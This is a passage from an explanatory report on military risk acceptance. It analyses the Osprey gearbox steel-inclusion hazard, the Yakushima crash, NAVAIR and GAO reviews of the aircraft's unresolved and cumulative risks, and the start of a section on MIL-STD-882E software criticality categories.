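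Later accounts are more definite. NAVAIR's December 2024 assessment counts the crash as an inclusion failure, and an Associated Press report in Newsday also blamed a manufacturing defect in the gears. This is probably right, but it is inferred from how often inclusions had cracked other gears. *Deadly Delay* (2024), a review of the investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, noted that the board did not give the age of the failed gearbox. Most inclusion failures happen early in a gear's life, so a low number of hours would have strengthened the case.

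Vice Adm. Carl Chebi, then commander of NAVAIR, told Congress in June 2024 that the program had "never seen" this material failure before. This was accurate only in the sense that no high-speed pinion had failed in an Osprey before. The program had seen inclusions break other gears for ten years, and its engineers had written several assessments of the danger.

### The assessments of 2012 to 2022

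Little is public about the 2012 assessment. The program office's principal for safety told the accident investigators that this assessment, like those of 2014 and 2020, had identified a 1D risk. The Air Current obtained the later reports, which Bell's engineers prepared and NAVAIR reviewed.

In 2014 the engineers had no trouble with severity, because the failure of certain gears could destroy the aircraft and kill the crew. To estimate probability, they combined three things:

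- how often inclusions had cracked gears in the past
- how much of the steel was in gears whose failure would be catastrophic
- how likely a cracked gear was to destroy the gearbox before the pilot could land.

The last of these was largely guesswork, because a damaged gearbox might run for a few minutes or several hours, depending on where the broken pieces went. The engineers assumed that in 50 percent of cases the failing gear would shed detectable chips of metal and the pilot would make a safe precautionary landing.

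The assessments' estimates of the catastrophic failure rate range from one in ten million flight hours to more than one in a million, depending on the assumptions. The program's boundary between Improbable and Remote is one in a million, so for a Catastrophic hazard this range includes both Medium and Serious risks. Suppose dangerous cracks occur 1.6 times per million flight hours. The risk is Medium if pilots land in time in half of the cases, which leaves 0.8 catastrophes per million hours, but Serious if they land in time in only a quarter, which leaves 1.2. The pilots' response to a warning light could therefore determine who had to accept the risk.

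The assessments also described the later accident fairly well. The engineers did not list the planetary pinions as critical parts, because the others could take over if one failed. But they noted that if a pinion broke in two, large pieces would disrupt the gears around it, with catastrophic results.

In 2014 Bell could not find a concrete way to reduce the risk, although its engineers wrote that better vibration monitoring might catch a slowly growing crack. Other industries had struggled with similar flaws. In 2016 an undetectable impurity caused an engine on an American Airlines Boeing 767 to break apart during takeoff in Chicago. The difficulty of finding a fix helps explain why the hazard remained, but a program can have a risk accepted before it knows how to fix the problem.

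The 2020 assessment added the share of flying time over open water as a factor. A pilot over land can usually put an Osprey down in a field, but one over the sea may have to keep flying while the gearbox deteriorates. The engineers estimated that Marine Corps and Air Force Ospreys spent about 20 percent of their flying time over open water and Navy Ospreys about 80 percent. Including this factor raised the expected rate for the Navy's aircraft to close to eight catastrophic failures per million flight hours.

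The Navy could not have seen from a fleet-wide rating of 1D that its own risk was so much higher. This is a good reason for each service in a joint program to have its own user representative, and for each representative to see the calculation as well as the code.

In 2022 the engineers rated the risk Medium, using lower shares of over-water flying (10 percent for the Air Force and 40 percent for the Navy) from a separate assessment of the clutch. That rating covered only steel with carbide networks, a defect that Bell had traced to a particular change in manufacturing. Carbide networks make steel less resistant to fracture, so more inclusions can start a crack. The Medium rating did not replace the Serious rating for inclusions in general. Halving the over-water share would hardly have been enough to lower the Serious rating for the Navy, because if the Navy's rate fell in proportion, it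 would still have been about four per million.

### "Those risks were not processed"

During the crash investigation, someone asked the program office's principal for safety whether the Air Force had completed any acceptances for the 2014 and 2020 risks. The official didn't know of any and added, "Those risks were not processed." The Air Force redacted much of the public transcript, so it is unclear why they weren't.

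The Osprey program already had Serious ratings that should have triggered a decision by a more senior official, whereas the program manager in the supply vehicle example had evidence of only a Medium risk. Osprey crews still flew for years with a risk that nobody at the right level had accepted.

Asking the services to accept the risk might not have grounded any aircraft. No gear had yet caused a crash, Bell had no fix to offer, and all three services wanted to keep flying, so their representatives would quite likely have agreed. But to ask, the program office would have had to show them the assessments, including the assumption that pilots would land promptly after a warning. Any of the services could then have rewritten its emergency procedures at little cost.

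Instead, the results stayed mostly within the program office. Brig. Gen. Michael Conley, who led the investigation, found that the office had given the assessments "insufficient treatment" and had "inadequately communicated" them to the services. According to the board, some assessments led to changes across the fleet, but others led to no changes or to ones that did not convey how serious the risk was, and nobody changed the training on how to respond to gearbox warnings.

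AP's *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash* called it rare for the Air Force to fault the program office in this way. In December 2025, more than two years after the crash, the Navy's review of the Osprey found that unrestricted access to safety data across the services was still "not universal", as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

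According to Newsday, the same review dated the manufacturing problem to 2006 and found that the program office "did not formally assess or accept this risk until March 2024". This seems to contradict the existence of the earlier assessments.

The key word is probably "formally", because Bell's engineers had already analyzed and rated the risk and NAVAIR had reviewed their work, but without processing it remained an engineering opinion that required no one to make a decision. NAVAIR began a new assessment in January 2024 and let the fleet fly again on March 8, so the acceptance in March was presumably part of the return to flight. The review may also have been referring to the hazard as engineers understood it after the crash, with the high-speed pinions now among the critical parts. Either way, the program had rated the hazard as Serious long before it sought acceptance. The dates 2006 and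 2011 are also compatible if the defect arose in 2006 and Bell Boeing and NAVAIR learned of it in 2011.

### What the crew knew

Magnetic detectors in the gearbox oil collect chips of metal. If a chip is small, the detector burns it off with an electric current and the crew sees a "chip burn" advisory. If three attempts to burn off a chip fail, a more serious "chips" caution appears with an audible tone. The table compares the Air Force's guidance on the day of the crash with the rules that Conley described afterward.

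| Local time | Warning for the left gearbox | Guidance at the time | Guidance after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | First chip burn | Continue | Land as soon as practical |
| 13:51 | Second chip burn | Continue | Land as soon as possible |
| 14:03 | Third chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Land as soon as possible |
| 14:09 and 14:18 | Fourth and fifth chip burns | Land as soon as practical | Land as soon as possible |
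| 14:21 | Chips caution | Land as soon as possible | Land as soon as possible |
| 14:39 | Gearbox fails | | |

An instruction to land "as soon as practical" let the pilot decide where and when to land. "As soon as possible" meant landing at the nearest safe area, although the pilot could still use discretion over water. Only an additional sign of trouble, such as an abnormal oil temperature, would have required the crew to land immediately, even if that meant ditching in the sea.

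When the third advisory appeared, an air base was about 10 miles behind the aircraft. The pilot, who was also commanding the other aircraft in the exercise, continued toward Okinawa, almost 300 nautical miles away over open water. He told the crew to note the time of each warning and watch for other signs. After the caution, he turned toward Yakushima, about 60 miles away. Another island had a runway only about 36 nautical miles away, and the aircraft could have landed vertically on a third, but the crew discussed neither option.

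Near Yakushima, the pilot waited for another aircraft to take off. A message then reported that the chip detector had failed. He was relieved because he took this to mean the earlier warnings had been false. In fact, the detector had collected so much metal that it had stopped working.

The board found that the pilot's decisions were a cause of the crash, along with the gearbox. That is fair, at least for the last 18 minutes, because the caution called for landing at the nearest safe place and he had closer places to land. The board also found that poor teamwork contributed, as did the squadron's decision to let him command both his aircraft and the airborne part of the exercise.

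His calm is easier to understand given what pilots usually saw. He told the crew that he had once had 100 or so chip burns in about 15 minutes, all from one sliver of metal. NAVAIR's January 2024 assessment, which The Air Current also obtained, counted more than 600 chips cautions since 2005. About 40 percent led mechanics to remove the gearbox. From 2019 to 2023, inclusions caused only 2 percent of the removals that followed chip warnings. If those proportions held throughout, about one caution in 125 came from an inclusion, and a pilot could fly Ospreys for an entire career without getting one of those.

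Crews therefore couldn't learn from flying how dangerous the rare case was. The engineers could have told them, because they had the fleet's data and knew what a broken pinion might do. An Air Force officer responsible for standards and evaluation told investigators that before the crash he hadn't thought chips could lead to the loss of a rotor so quickly.

Yakushima also cast doubt on the engineers' assumption that pilots would land promptly. The gear shed plenty of chips and the detectors worked as designed, but the pilot didn't land, and for the first 12 minutes of warnings his manual didn't tell him to. The assessments had given credit for prompt landings that pilots hadn't been told to make. Nobody had verified that this procedure, the weakest kind of mitigation, was in place.

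The new guidance would have required the crew to land as soon as possible from 13:51, when the aircraft was near Miyazaki's international airport and had about 48 minutes of flying left. This would very probably have saved them. The drawback is that crews now have to interrupt missions for chip burns, most of which are harmless. The new rules also don't cover the worst case, because they allow crews to fly up to 30 minutes from a landing site, while ground tests after the crash showed that a cracked high-speed pinion could lead to catastrophic failure in as little as five minutes.

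### The calculation of December 2024

Another gear broke in November 2024, as an Air Force Osprey was about to touch down at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. The gearbox case ruptured and the crew lost an engine, but the aircraft landed. The services paused flying again. NAVAIR's next assessment, dated December 17, counted 20 inclusion failures in about 800,000 flight hours.

Three of the 20 mattered most for the estimate. One was the Yakushima crash, and the other two were near misses, the Cannon failure and a gear that failed in a factory. That gear had passed its normal test, but a fire at Bell's plant in 2020 led the company to take the gearbox apart, clean it and test it again. The gear failed during the second test. Without the fire, Bell would have sent it to the fleet.

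Three events in 800,000 flight hours is a rate of 3.75 per million hours. NAVAIR also calculated a theoretical rate of 7.45 per million from the number of critical gear sections and the weight of X-53 in them. The assessment treats this second figure as an upper bound.

The program office had by then decided to make the gearbox parts from triple-melt steel, which is melted in a vacuum one more time to remove more impurities. NAVAIR expected this to reduce inclusion failures by 85 percent. The table applies that reduction to three possible starting rates.

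| Basis of the estimate | Catastrophic failures per million flight hours | After an 85 percent reduction | Code and risk level with the new steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash alone | 1.25 | 0.19 | 1E, Medium |
| The crash and two near misses | 3.75 | 0.56 | 1E, Medium |
| NAVAIR's theoretical estimate | 7.45 | 1.12 | 1D, Serious |

NAVAIR used the theoretical estimate and concluded that the risk would remain 1D "for the foreseeable future". A reduction of 87 percent instead of 85 would have been enough to bring that estimate below one per million, and the observed rate would be well below one per million with the new steel. Three events are too few to show whether the new steel would bring the true rate below that level, since they are consistent with any true rate from about 0.8 to 11 per million with the old steel.

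Choosing the higher figure was cautious and kept the decision with more senior officials and the users. If NAVAIR had started from the observed rate, the program manager could eventually have accepted the risk of the modified aircraft under the department's rule.

Even the 1D rating depends on measuring the risk per flight hour, as with the F-35's ejection seat. The 800,000 flight hours, spread over roughly 400 Ospreys, come to about 2,000 per aircraft. At 7.45 per million flight hours, each aircraft's chance of a catastrophic gear failure in that time is about 0.015, which is Probable on the standard's example bands for the life of one item. That would make the code 1B and the risk High. With triple-melt steel, the chance would be about 0.002 and the risk would still be High. The program is free to use flight hours, but doing so keeps the decision to accept the risk one level below the component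 acquisition executive.

The old rates are also far above what designers normally aim for. A Defense Department handbook on airworthiness sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours. The Osprey fleet has recently flown about 42,000 hours a year, judging by the total that Dougherty and Walsh gave Congress. At that pace, the observed rate would mean a catastrophic failure about every six years, and the theoretical rate would mean one about every three years. With triple-melt gears throughout the fleet, the theoretical rate would fall to about one every 21 years.

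NAVAIR added tighter restrictions for aircraft with newer gearboxes, because gears that have flown beyond a certain number of hours are less likely to contain a dangerous inclusion. The threshold is secret, but 90 percent of the gears that failed had not reached it. The tighter restrictions cannot protect crews from failures in gears that have passed the threshold, which made up the other 10 percent.

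### Whether acknowledgment is concurrence

This time the program office shared the assessment with the operators, and Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments. The Air Current concluded that the services had evidently decided the risk was worth the Osprey's speed and range.

The department's rule, however, calls for "formal concurrence", which means agreeing that the responsible official may accept the risk, with the power to refuse. Acknowledging a risk only confirms that one has been informed of it. F-35 pilots, for example, acknowledged the notice about their ejection seat but had no say in whether the risk was accepted.

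The commanders' signatures probably served as concurrence in practice. All three services signed, as a joint program requires, and commanders who objected could have kept their aircraft grounded. They also knew the estimated rate and that new steel was unlikely to bring the risk below Serious. Public information doesn't show whether the signatures met the formal requirement. The signers had to be the designated user representatives, or authorized to sign for them, and they had to agree before an official at program executive officer level accepted the risk.

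The distinction would matter most after another crash, when a commander who had only acknowledged the assessment could reasonably argue that the acquisition officials had made the decision. If the program follows Task 106, its hazard record should settle the question by naming any user authority who concurred.

The agreement also has no clear end date, because "the foreseeable future" is too vague. A limit tied to the installation of the new gears, in line with Forbes's advice, would require the program to return to the users if the work fell behind.

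### Why the Navy extended concurrence to Medium risks

The principal for safety also told investigators that, as of September 2023, NAVAIR was seeking users' concurrence for Medium risks with Catastrophic severity, a step the department's rule doesn't require. The change came two months before the Yakushima crash, so the crash can't have prompted it. NAVAIR also began its review of the Osprey that September, after three accidents had killed 12 service members in 18 months.

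The Navy doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly. The most likely reason is that the department's rule depends heavily on the probability letter. The Osprey assessments show that this letter can depend heavily on assumptions about pilots' reactions or time spent over the sea. Users often know more about both than the engineers do.

Under the new practice, the program would have had to take the 2022 assessment of carbide networks to the users despite its Medium rating. Once the triple-melt gears are in service, better data could lower the inclusion risk from 1D to 1E. The users would then still have a say under the new practice, which they would lose under the department's rule alone.

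Extending the concurrence requirement to more risks would have made no difference to the 2014 and 2020 assessments, which already required concurrence. The extension helps only if the program office submits those risks for acceptance.

### The new gears

The program office planned to start fielding triple-melt gears in the summer of 2025 but later pushed the expected start of deliveries back to January 2026. According to the report in Newsday, the fix will not be complete until 2033. The average risk will fall slowly in the meantime. When aircraft with the new gears account for half of all flying, NAVAIR's theoretical estimate implies about 4.3 catastrophic failures per million hours across the fleet, but a crew in an unmodified Osprey will still face the old rate.

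In 2021, before the crash, NAVAIR invited small companies to develop a process that would greatly reduce inclusions in X-53 steel without raising its cost. One of them, Ampere Scientific, had demonstrated its technology in a laboratory by August 2024 and was preparing industrial trials.

The Air Current reported in December 2025 that mechanics had also begun installing equipment to monitor gearbox vibration, 11 years after Bell's engineers suggested that better monitoring might help. The aircraft that crashed off Yakushima had recorded unusual vibrations five minutes before the first chip warning, but its crew could not see the data, which mechanics could download only after landing.

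Until enough aircraft have the new parts, the main protection is the 30-minute limit on distance from a landing site. Chebi said in 2024 that he did not expect to lift the restrictions before mid-2025. The Congressional Research Service has since reported that the program office is working toward a return to full operations in 2026, about seven years before the last aircraft are due to receive triple-melt gears. In December 2025, NAVAIR reaffirmed the Osprey's airworthiness only "under established controls". If NAVAIR lifts the limit for aircraft that still have the old gears, their crews will again fly long distances over water with the steel that Bell's engineers rated as a Serious risk in 2020. That would be a new event risk, and the program would need a new risk acceptance, with all three services concurring, before the first such flight.

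## The Osprey's hazard list as a whole: old entries and risks that add up

The clutch and the gear steel are two entries in NAVAIR's long list of identified Osprey hazards, each of which has its own system safety risk assessment. Two reviews published in December 2025 looked at the whole list, one by NAVAIR itself and one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Both found that dangerous entries had stayed unresolved for years. NAVAIR also found that it did not regularly assess the entries' combined risk.

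### What the labels count

The program office had identified 79 of these assessments since 2010, as Moldafsky told Congress on the GAO's behalf in February 2026. The table gives their status in June 2025.

| Status | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 45 | Mitigations complete, remaining risk accepted |
| Open | 19 | Not yet analyzed or mitigated |
| Monitor | 15 | Under study for trends, response undecided |

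These labels overlap in confusing ways. "Open" should mean that nobody has analyzed the risk, but engineers must at least have rated the unresolved entries, because the GAO could sort them into Serious and Medium. "Monitor" should mean that the program has yet to choose a response, but it has already accepted six of the 15 hazards for the life of the aircraft. Those six are general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, wires and aerial refueling. The program office leaves them off the closed list so it can watch for trends and keep commanders and crews informed, which seems sensible.

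NAVAIR's review used two more labels for unresolved risks, according to The Air Current. Some are "controlled", such as the risk that an engine will suddenly lose power and surge during a landing in poor visibility. Others are "accepted", such as the risk that the cabin will give way in a crash.

The GAO's three labels don't show whether the right official accepted a risk before anyone flew with it. Crews are exposed to every hazard in an aircraft that is already in service, so the department's rule requires a risk acceptance for each of the 19 open entries, even if the program has no fix. It is unclear how many of the 19 have been accepted. Dougherty and Walsh told Congress that the program was dealing with potential safety concerns "before risk acceptance is considered". They may have meant concerns that engineers had not yet confirmed as hazards. Handling a confirmed hazard that way would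 be the practice that the department's 2007 memo was meant to end.

### Why the entries are so old

Leaving out the six general hazards, the GAO counted 28 unresolved assessments with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen were between six and 14 years old. Marine Corps Times (2025) reported that eight were Serious risks with potentially catastrophic results and a median age of 10 years, and 18 were Medium risks with a median age of almost nine. The other two may be Serious risks with less severe results, since NAVAIR's review lists one risk rated 2C.

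NAVAIR also counted 28 risks, but a different set. It included only risks that could be catastrophic, and rated 12 as 1D and 16 as 1E. NAVAIR has 12 potentially catastrophic risks rated Serious and the GAO has eight, perhaps because NAVAIR included some of the general hazards. Defense One reported that NAVAIR's 28 risks were more than 10 years old on average, the highest average age for any aircraft in the Navy's inventory.

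The longer a hazard remains, the more chances it has to cause a crash. At the fleet's recent pace of about 42,000 flight hours a year, a 1D risk that lasts 10 years has at least a 34 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the program had fixed the same hazard after three years, the chance would have been about 12 percent.

NAVAIR blamed the delays on "limitations in material solutions, funding prioritization, and urgency". Officials gave the GAO similar reasons, including difficult engineering, funding that shifted to other priorities, and the difficulty of taking aircraft out of service in three fleets of very different sizes. The Marine Corps had 348 of the 429 Ospreys in June 2025, so any fleet-wide change presumably depends mostly on its budget and schedule. The officials also said there was no continuous process for reviewing mitigation plans and their milestones. Without one, a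 fix could easily have fallen behind schedule.

Among Navy aircraft, only the F-35 had more unresolved catastrophic risks than the Osprey, but just two of the F-35's were rated 1D. The Osprey had more 1D risks than any other aircraft. Such comparisons are rough, because a program that looks harder for hazards will have a longer list, and different engineers may rate the same hazard differently, as they did with the F-35's ejection seat in 2017. Still, this comparison came from NAVAIR, which is responsible for both aircraft and has little reason to make the Osprey look worse.

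### Twelve small numbers

NAVAIR strictly enforces airworthiness standards when it first certifies an aircraft as safe to fly, but the review found that it "does not regularly revisit" those certifications to analyze accumulated risk. McDonald's *NAVAIR review uncovers safety and readiness issues in V-22 tiltrotor* lists the standards for assessing accumulated risk among four causes of the Osprey's problems. The Southern Maryland Chronicle described the finding as a lack of standards for cumulative risk. Officials therefore accept risks one at a time, with no agreed limit for the total.

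The 12 risks in the most serious group are each rated at one or more catastrophes per million flight hours, so their combined rate is at least 12 per million. At that rate, there would be about 10 catastrophes in 800,000 flight hours.

According to The Air Current, six of the 12 risks had materialized in 74 in-flight events over the life of the program, and NAVAIR recorded catastrophic outcomes in three of those events. Two of the three are probably the crashes in California and off Yakushima. The third may be the May 2015 crash in Hawaii that killed two Marines after an engine took in sand during a landing and stalled.

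The next table shows how likely three or fewer catastrophes would be under different assumptions, if the 12 risks cause crashes independently of each other.

| Assumption | Expected catastrophes in 800,000 hours | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 risks at one per million hours | 9.6 | 1.4% |
| Gear inclusions at NAVAIR's theoretical 7.45 per million, the other 11 risks at one per million | 14.8 | 0.03% |
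| All 12 risks at one per million, but present for only half of the hours | 4.8 | 29% |

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap if the ratings are right and applied to the whole period. The engineers may have been cautious. For the gears, NAVAIR based its conclusion on a theoretical rate about twice the observed one. Half of the 12 risks have never occurred in flight, so their ratings must rest mostly on analysis. The observed total of 3.75 catastrophes per million hours averages about 0.3 for each of the 12 risks, which would be a 1E rating. But three events are too few to settle the question, since they are consistent with a true total of up to about 11 per million hours, only slightly below the minimum that the ratings imply.

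Mitigations may also have prevented some crashes. The 800-hour limit on the clutch assembly probably did, but it took effect in 2023, after the fleet had flown most of its hours. The flight restrictions for the gears are even more recent. There is more reason to expect these measures to reduce crashes in future than to credit them for the small number so far.

Some hazards, such as those from aging parts or a later modification, may not have existed for the whole 800,000 hours. The last row of the table shows how much difference this could make.

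The sum may also count some crashes twice, because a cabin can collapse in a crash only if something else has caused the crash. If a gear failure brings down an Osprey and the cabin then collapses on the passengers, two of the 12 risks have occurred but there has been only one catastrophe. A proper total would have to separate the causes of crashes from the things that make them deadlier.

The definition of a catastrophe also makes a large difference. According to another count from the same review, quoted by Defense One, known material risks had "resulted in catastrophic outcomes in 5 of the 12" Class A mishaps (the most serious category) in four years. At the minimum rate and the recent pace of flying, the 12 risks rated 1D should have produced about two catastrophes in that time. Five is more than that, so by this count the engineers may not have been cautious enough.

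The two counts must be based on different definitions, since one is three catastrophic outcomes over the life of the program and the other is five in four years. Some of the five may have come from risks rated 1E or happened on the ground. At least some of them probably killed nobody. Four Osprey crashes from 2022 on were fatal, and investigators blamed clutch or gearbox failures in only two.

### Why counting entries isn't enough

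The number of entries is a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose the gears fail at NAVAIR's theoretical rate and each of the other 11 risks causes one catastrophe per million hours, for a total of 18.45. NAVAIR expects the new triple-melt steel to reduce gear failures by 85 percent, which would lower the total by 6.3 per million hours, more than eliminating six of the other risks would. But the gear risk would still be 1D, so the list would have the same 12 entries at that level.

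The 16 risks rated 1E also add to the total. Each is below one catastrophe per million hours, but the rating doesn't show how far below. If they averaged 0.5 per million hours, together they would add eight, more than the upper estimate for the gears. Under the department's rule, the program manager could accept all 16, one at a time, without the users' formal agreement. NAVAIR's newer practice of seeking that agreement for Medium risks with Catastrophic severity helps, but the users still agree to one hazard at a time.

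Ratings also depend on how engineers divide the hazards into records. If two flaws in a part each cause 0.7 catastrophes per million hours, a single record covering both would be rated 1D, but separate records would each be rated 1E, and neither would have to go to a more senior official.

A limit on the total would prevent this. If a new hazard pushed the aircraft's total risk over the limit, a senior official would have to accept the higher total or order the program to reduce some other risk. Programs would need to estimate rates as well as assign letters, and to look for overlaps such as the cabin risk. The rates would often be guesses, as the gear assessments were, but the program already uses such estimates to choose the letters.

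NAVAIR has taken a step in this direction by requiring every program executive officer to review all of a program's risks each year. Programs must also brief users annually on open risks, interim measures and plans. An executive who sees all 28 catastrophic risks together is more likely to ask about their combined risk. In NAVAIR's announcement of the review, Dougherty also promised "clear risk thresholds", but did not say whether they would apply to single hazards or to the aircraft as a whole.

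### Tired mechanics and new pilots

The list covers only system risks, which for the Osprey means possible failures of airframe and engine parts. Units that fly the aircraft told the GAO that some of their top safety concerns were about people. Mechanics had too much work to keep enough aircraft ready for training, and their skills did not always match the work. Pilots had fewer opportunities to gain experience and were moving through initial training faster than in earlier years.

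The program office treated these concerns as outside the scope of its process because each service has authority over its own personnel and training. A program manager can't, for example, assign more mechanics to a Marine squadron. As a result, nobody in the process analyzed these risks or identified ways to address them. Commanders may accept operational risk, but they had no equivalent list of these hazards with ratings and plans.

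These risks may well be the larger part of the problem. In the GAO's analysis of serious accidents, 138 of the 242 reported causes (57 percent) were human errors in operating the aircraft, including poor supervision and training, and 73 (30 percent) were failures of parts or systems. An accident can have several causes, and defense officials told the GAO that Osprey accidents often involve both kinds.

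The division also makes some of the system ratings less reliable. A life limit, such as the one on the clutch, works only if mechanics record a part's hours correctly and replace it on time. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported that NAVAIR checked logbooks and found more than 40 safety-critical components in use beyond their airworthiness limits. The GAO also found inaccurate maintenance data, including data for critical parts with limited lives. If a rating assumes that crews never fly with an expired part, poor record-keeping can make the rating too low even when the aircraft itself hasn't changed.

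The rule could leave the decision with the commanders who control personnel and still include their risks in the same list. For example, a record might note that a rating depends on replacing a part every 800 hours and name the command that must ensure this. Moldafsky similarly told Congress that without a process covering both kinds of risk, the services couldn't determine which risks to reduce and which to accept.

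### The program's record and the case against the auditors

The V-22 Joint Program Office's slide deck *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) reports that the office has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006 and downgraded five Serious risks. At the time of the slides, it had completed 176 safety-related hardware changes and 72 software changes, with 69 more in progress. The office performs about 50 safety analyses a year and holds safety reviews monthly, semiannually and annually.

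These figures are a useful correction, because a list of unresolved hazards leaves out those that engineers have removed. But the word "eliminated" may be too strong. Dougherty and Walsh credited the improvements to modifications, maintenance procedures and aircrew training, and under MIL-STD-882E, training can lower a risk but can't eliminate a hazard. Perhaps training accounted only for the downgrades.

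Progress has also been slow compared with the number of risks that remain. The program eliminated 29 risks in 20 years. At that pace, it would need roughly 19 years to clear the 28 remaining on NAVAIR's list, even if engineers found no new ones. The services expect to fly the Osprey for more than 30 years.

Laird (2025) offered a different defense in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, arguing that the GAO had made the aircraft look unusually dangerous. The GAO emphasized that accident rates in fiscal 2023 and 2024 were well above the average for the previous eight years. Laird preferred to use the decade from 2015 to 2024, when the Marine Corps version had about 2.56 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the service's average of 2.67 for all its aircraft. He also objected that the GAO had combined Class A mishaps with the less serious Class B.

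Laird has a point about the Marine Corps. The GAO stressed that the service's Osprey had one of the 10 highest combined accident rates among 21 types of naval aircraft in nine of 10 years, but this only puts it in roughly the upper half. He also cited another estimate of about 3.4 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours over 10 years, without explaining the difference.

The case is weaker for the Air Force, whose Osprey had the highest combined rate among 37 aircraft types in five of nine years. The fleet's small size hardly explains so many bad years, even though a few accidents can change its rate a lot. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, the average rate was 62 percent higher in the Marine Corps and 75 percent higher in the Air Force than in fiscal 2015 through 2022.

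Laird also complained that the GAO had treated maintenance and training as secondary. That is hard to reconcile with the GAO's first recommendation, that the program include and prioritize risks in those areas. His complaint applies better to the program's own process.

Laird also criticized the GAO for ignoring the Osprey's purpose. Its speed and range can get wounded troops to a hospital sooner and shorten the time that Marines spend under fire, so replacing it with a slower helicopter could lead to more deaths. That is a good reason for users to accept more risk than they would in another aircraft. But they would need to know the total risk to judge whether the benefits justify it. Laird's criticism of the accident statistics doesn't affect the number or age of the entries in the hazard list.

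### What has happened to the recommendations

NAVAIR, the program office, and Dougherty and Walsh all said that NAVAIR's review made 32 recommendations. Moldafsky testified that the final report contained 34. None of them explained the difference, which may come from how they counted recommendations with several parts.

Dougherty and Walsh reported that by February 2026, 24 of the 32 recommendations were closed, planning was under way for five, and the program was monitoring progress on plans for the other three. Here again, an item can be closed before the risk is reduced. One recommendation was to develop plans by August 2025 for mitigating the open risks, and the program could close it by writing the plans, years before anyone installed the parts.

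The planned completion dates for fitting the new gearboxes differ by two to six years. At the hearing on February 10, 2026, Walsh said that every Osprey would have them by 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The next day NAVAIR gave 2029 for the Air Force and Navy and 2033 for the Marine Corps, Defense One (2026) reported. The later dates are more plausible because each aircraft needs two gearboxes and the program was receiving 12 a month. Equipping 429 aircraft would take about six years at that rate.

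According to *Lawmakers grill military leaders at V-22 hearing*, a post on the aviation blog Alert 5, officials also told the hearing that the new steel would reduce impurities by an order of magnitude and lower the gear risk from Serious to Medium. In its December 2024 assessment, NAVAIR had expected an 85 percent reduction and a risk that stayed Serious. A 90 percent reduction in gear failures would lower even the assessment's theoretical rate to about 0.75 per million hours, which is 1E, a Medium risk. The post mentions no test results to support the new figure. If NAVAIR adopts it, the program manager could accept the risk for aircraft with the new gears, so the evidence for the extra five percentage points needs careful review.

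The GAO made five recommendations of its own. The Defense Department should:

- improve the way the program handles all safety risks, including those from maintenance and operations
- decide who is responsible for resolving known risks and review their progress regularly
- share hazard and accident reports among the services
- hold regular meetings on emergency procedures and knowledge of the aircraft
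- review maintenance guidance and make sure units use the system for tracking parts by serial number.

The department agreed to all five of Moldafsky's recommendations, and Dougherty and Walsh told Congress that it was carrying them out. As of July 2026, the GAO still listed all five as open and was monitoring the department's actions.

The most visible change is a Joint V-22 Leadership Forum, which first met in January 2026. Its leaders are the Marine Corps' deputy commandant for aviation and the commanders of Naval Air Forces, Air Force Special Operations Command and NAVAIR. They report to the services' vice chiefs. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who led Air Force Special Operations Command as of September 2025, had faulted the program office in his investigation of the Yakushima crash.

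The forum includes senior officers from all three services that fly the aircraft, so it could be a good place to review the total risk and decide who pays for a fix. It also addresses a gap that the GAO found in reforms from 2024, which had focused on the Navy and Marine Corps versions and left out the Air Force's efforts. Dougherty and Walsh said that the program office was carrying out plans to address system and non-system risks.

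Rep. John Garamendi called completion dates of 2033 or 2034 "simply too far out and not acceptable" and asked for specific proposals to put in that year's defense bill. Rep. Joe Courtney suggested writing some of the recommendations into law, as Congress did after two Navy ships had fatal collisions in 2017. The Osprey's history supports that idea. According to NAVAIR, reviews of the aircraft in 2001, 2009 and 2017 "lacked mechanisms for tracking implementation or accountability", and the program carried out little of what they proposed.

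## Accepting the risk of software and machine-learning functions in weapons

Engineers put at least a rough probability on the failure of the F-35's ejection seat and the Osprey's clutch and gears. Doing this for a software mistake is harder. A gear cracks because of a flaw in that particular gear, so engineers can count failures across a fleet and calculate a rate. A design mistake in a program is in every copy from the first day, but it causes an error only when a copy receives a certain combination of inputs. Running 1,000 copies on identical inputs would produce the same answer 1,000 times, which wouldn't help engineers estimate how often that combination will occur in service.

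For this reason, the Department of Defense doesn't let programs rate software by severity and probability alone. MIL-STD-882E says it is "difficult at best" to determine the probability that a single software function will fail, and rules out basing it on historical data. Ruling out historical data is slightly too strong, since software that has run unchanged for years has a useful failure record. But weapon software rarely stays unchanged for long, and any update can add mistakes.

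### From control category to accepting official

The standard replaces probability with the degree of control that software has over dangerous hardware. *MIL-STD-882E*, a talk on the software process (Smith, 2012), described four steps. Engineers start with a known hazard and its severity, decide how much control the software has, combine the two ratings into an index, and check whether the program has finished the work that the index requires.

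There are five software control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. This category also covers a display that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a person or another controller must complete, and redundant, independent protections cover each hazardous condition.
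4. Influential: the software gives operators safety information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact: the software neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information.

The next table combines these categories with the standard's four severity levels to give the software criticality index.

| Control category | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
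|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

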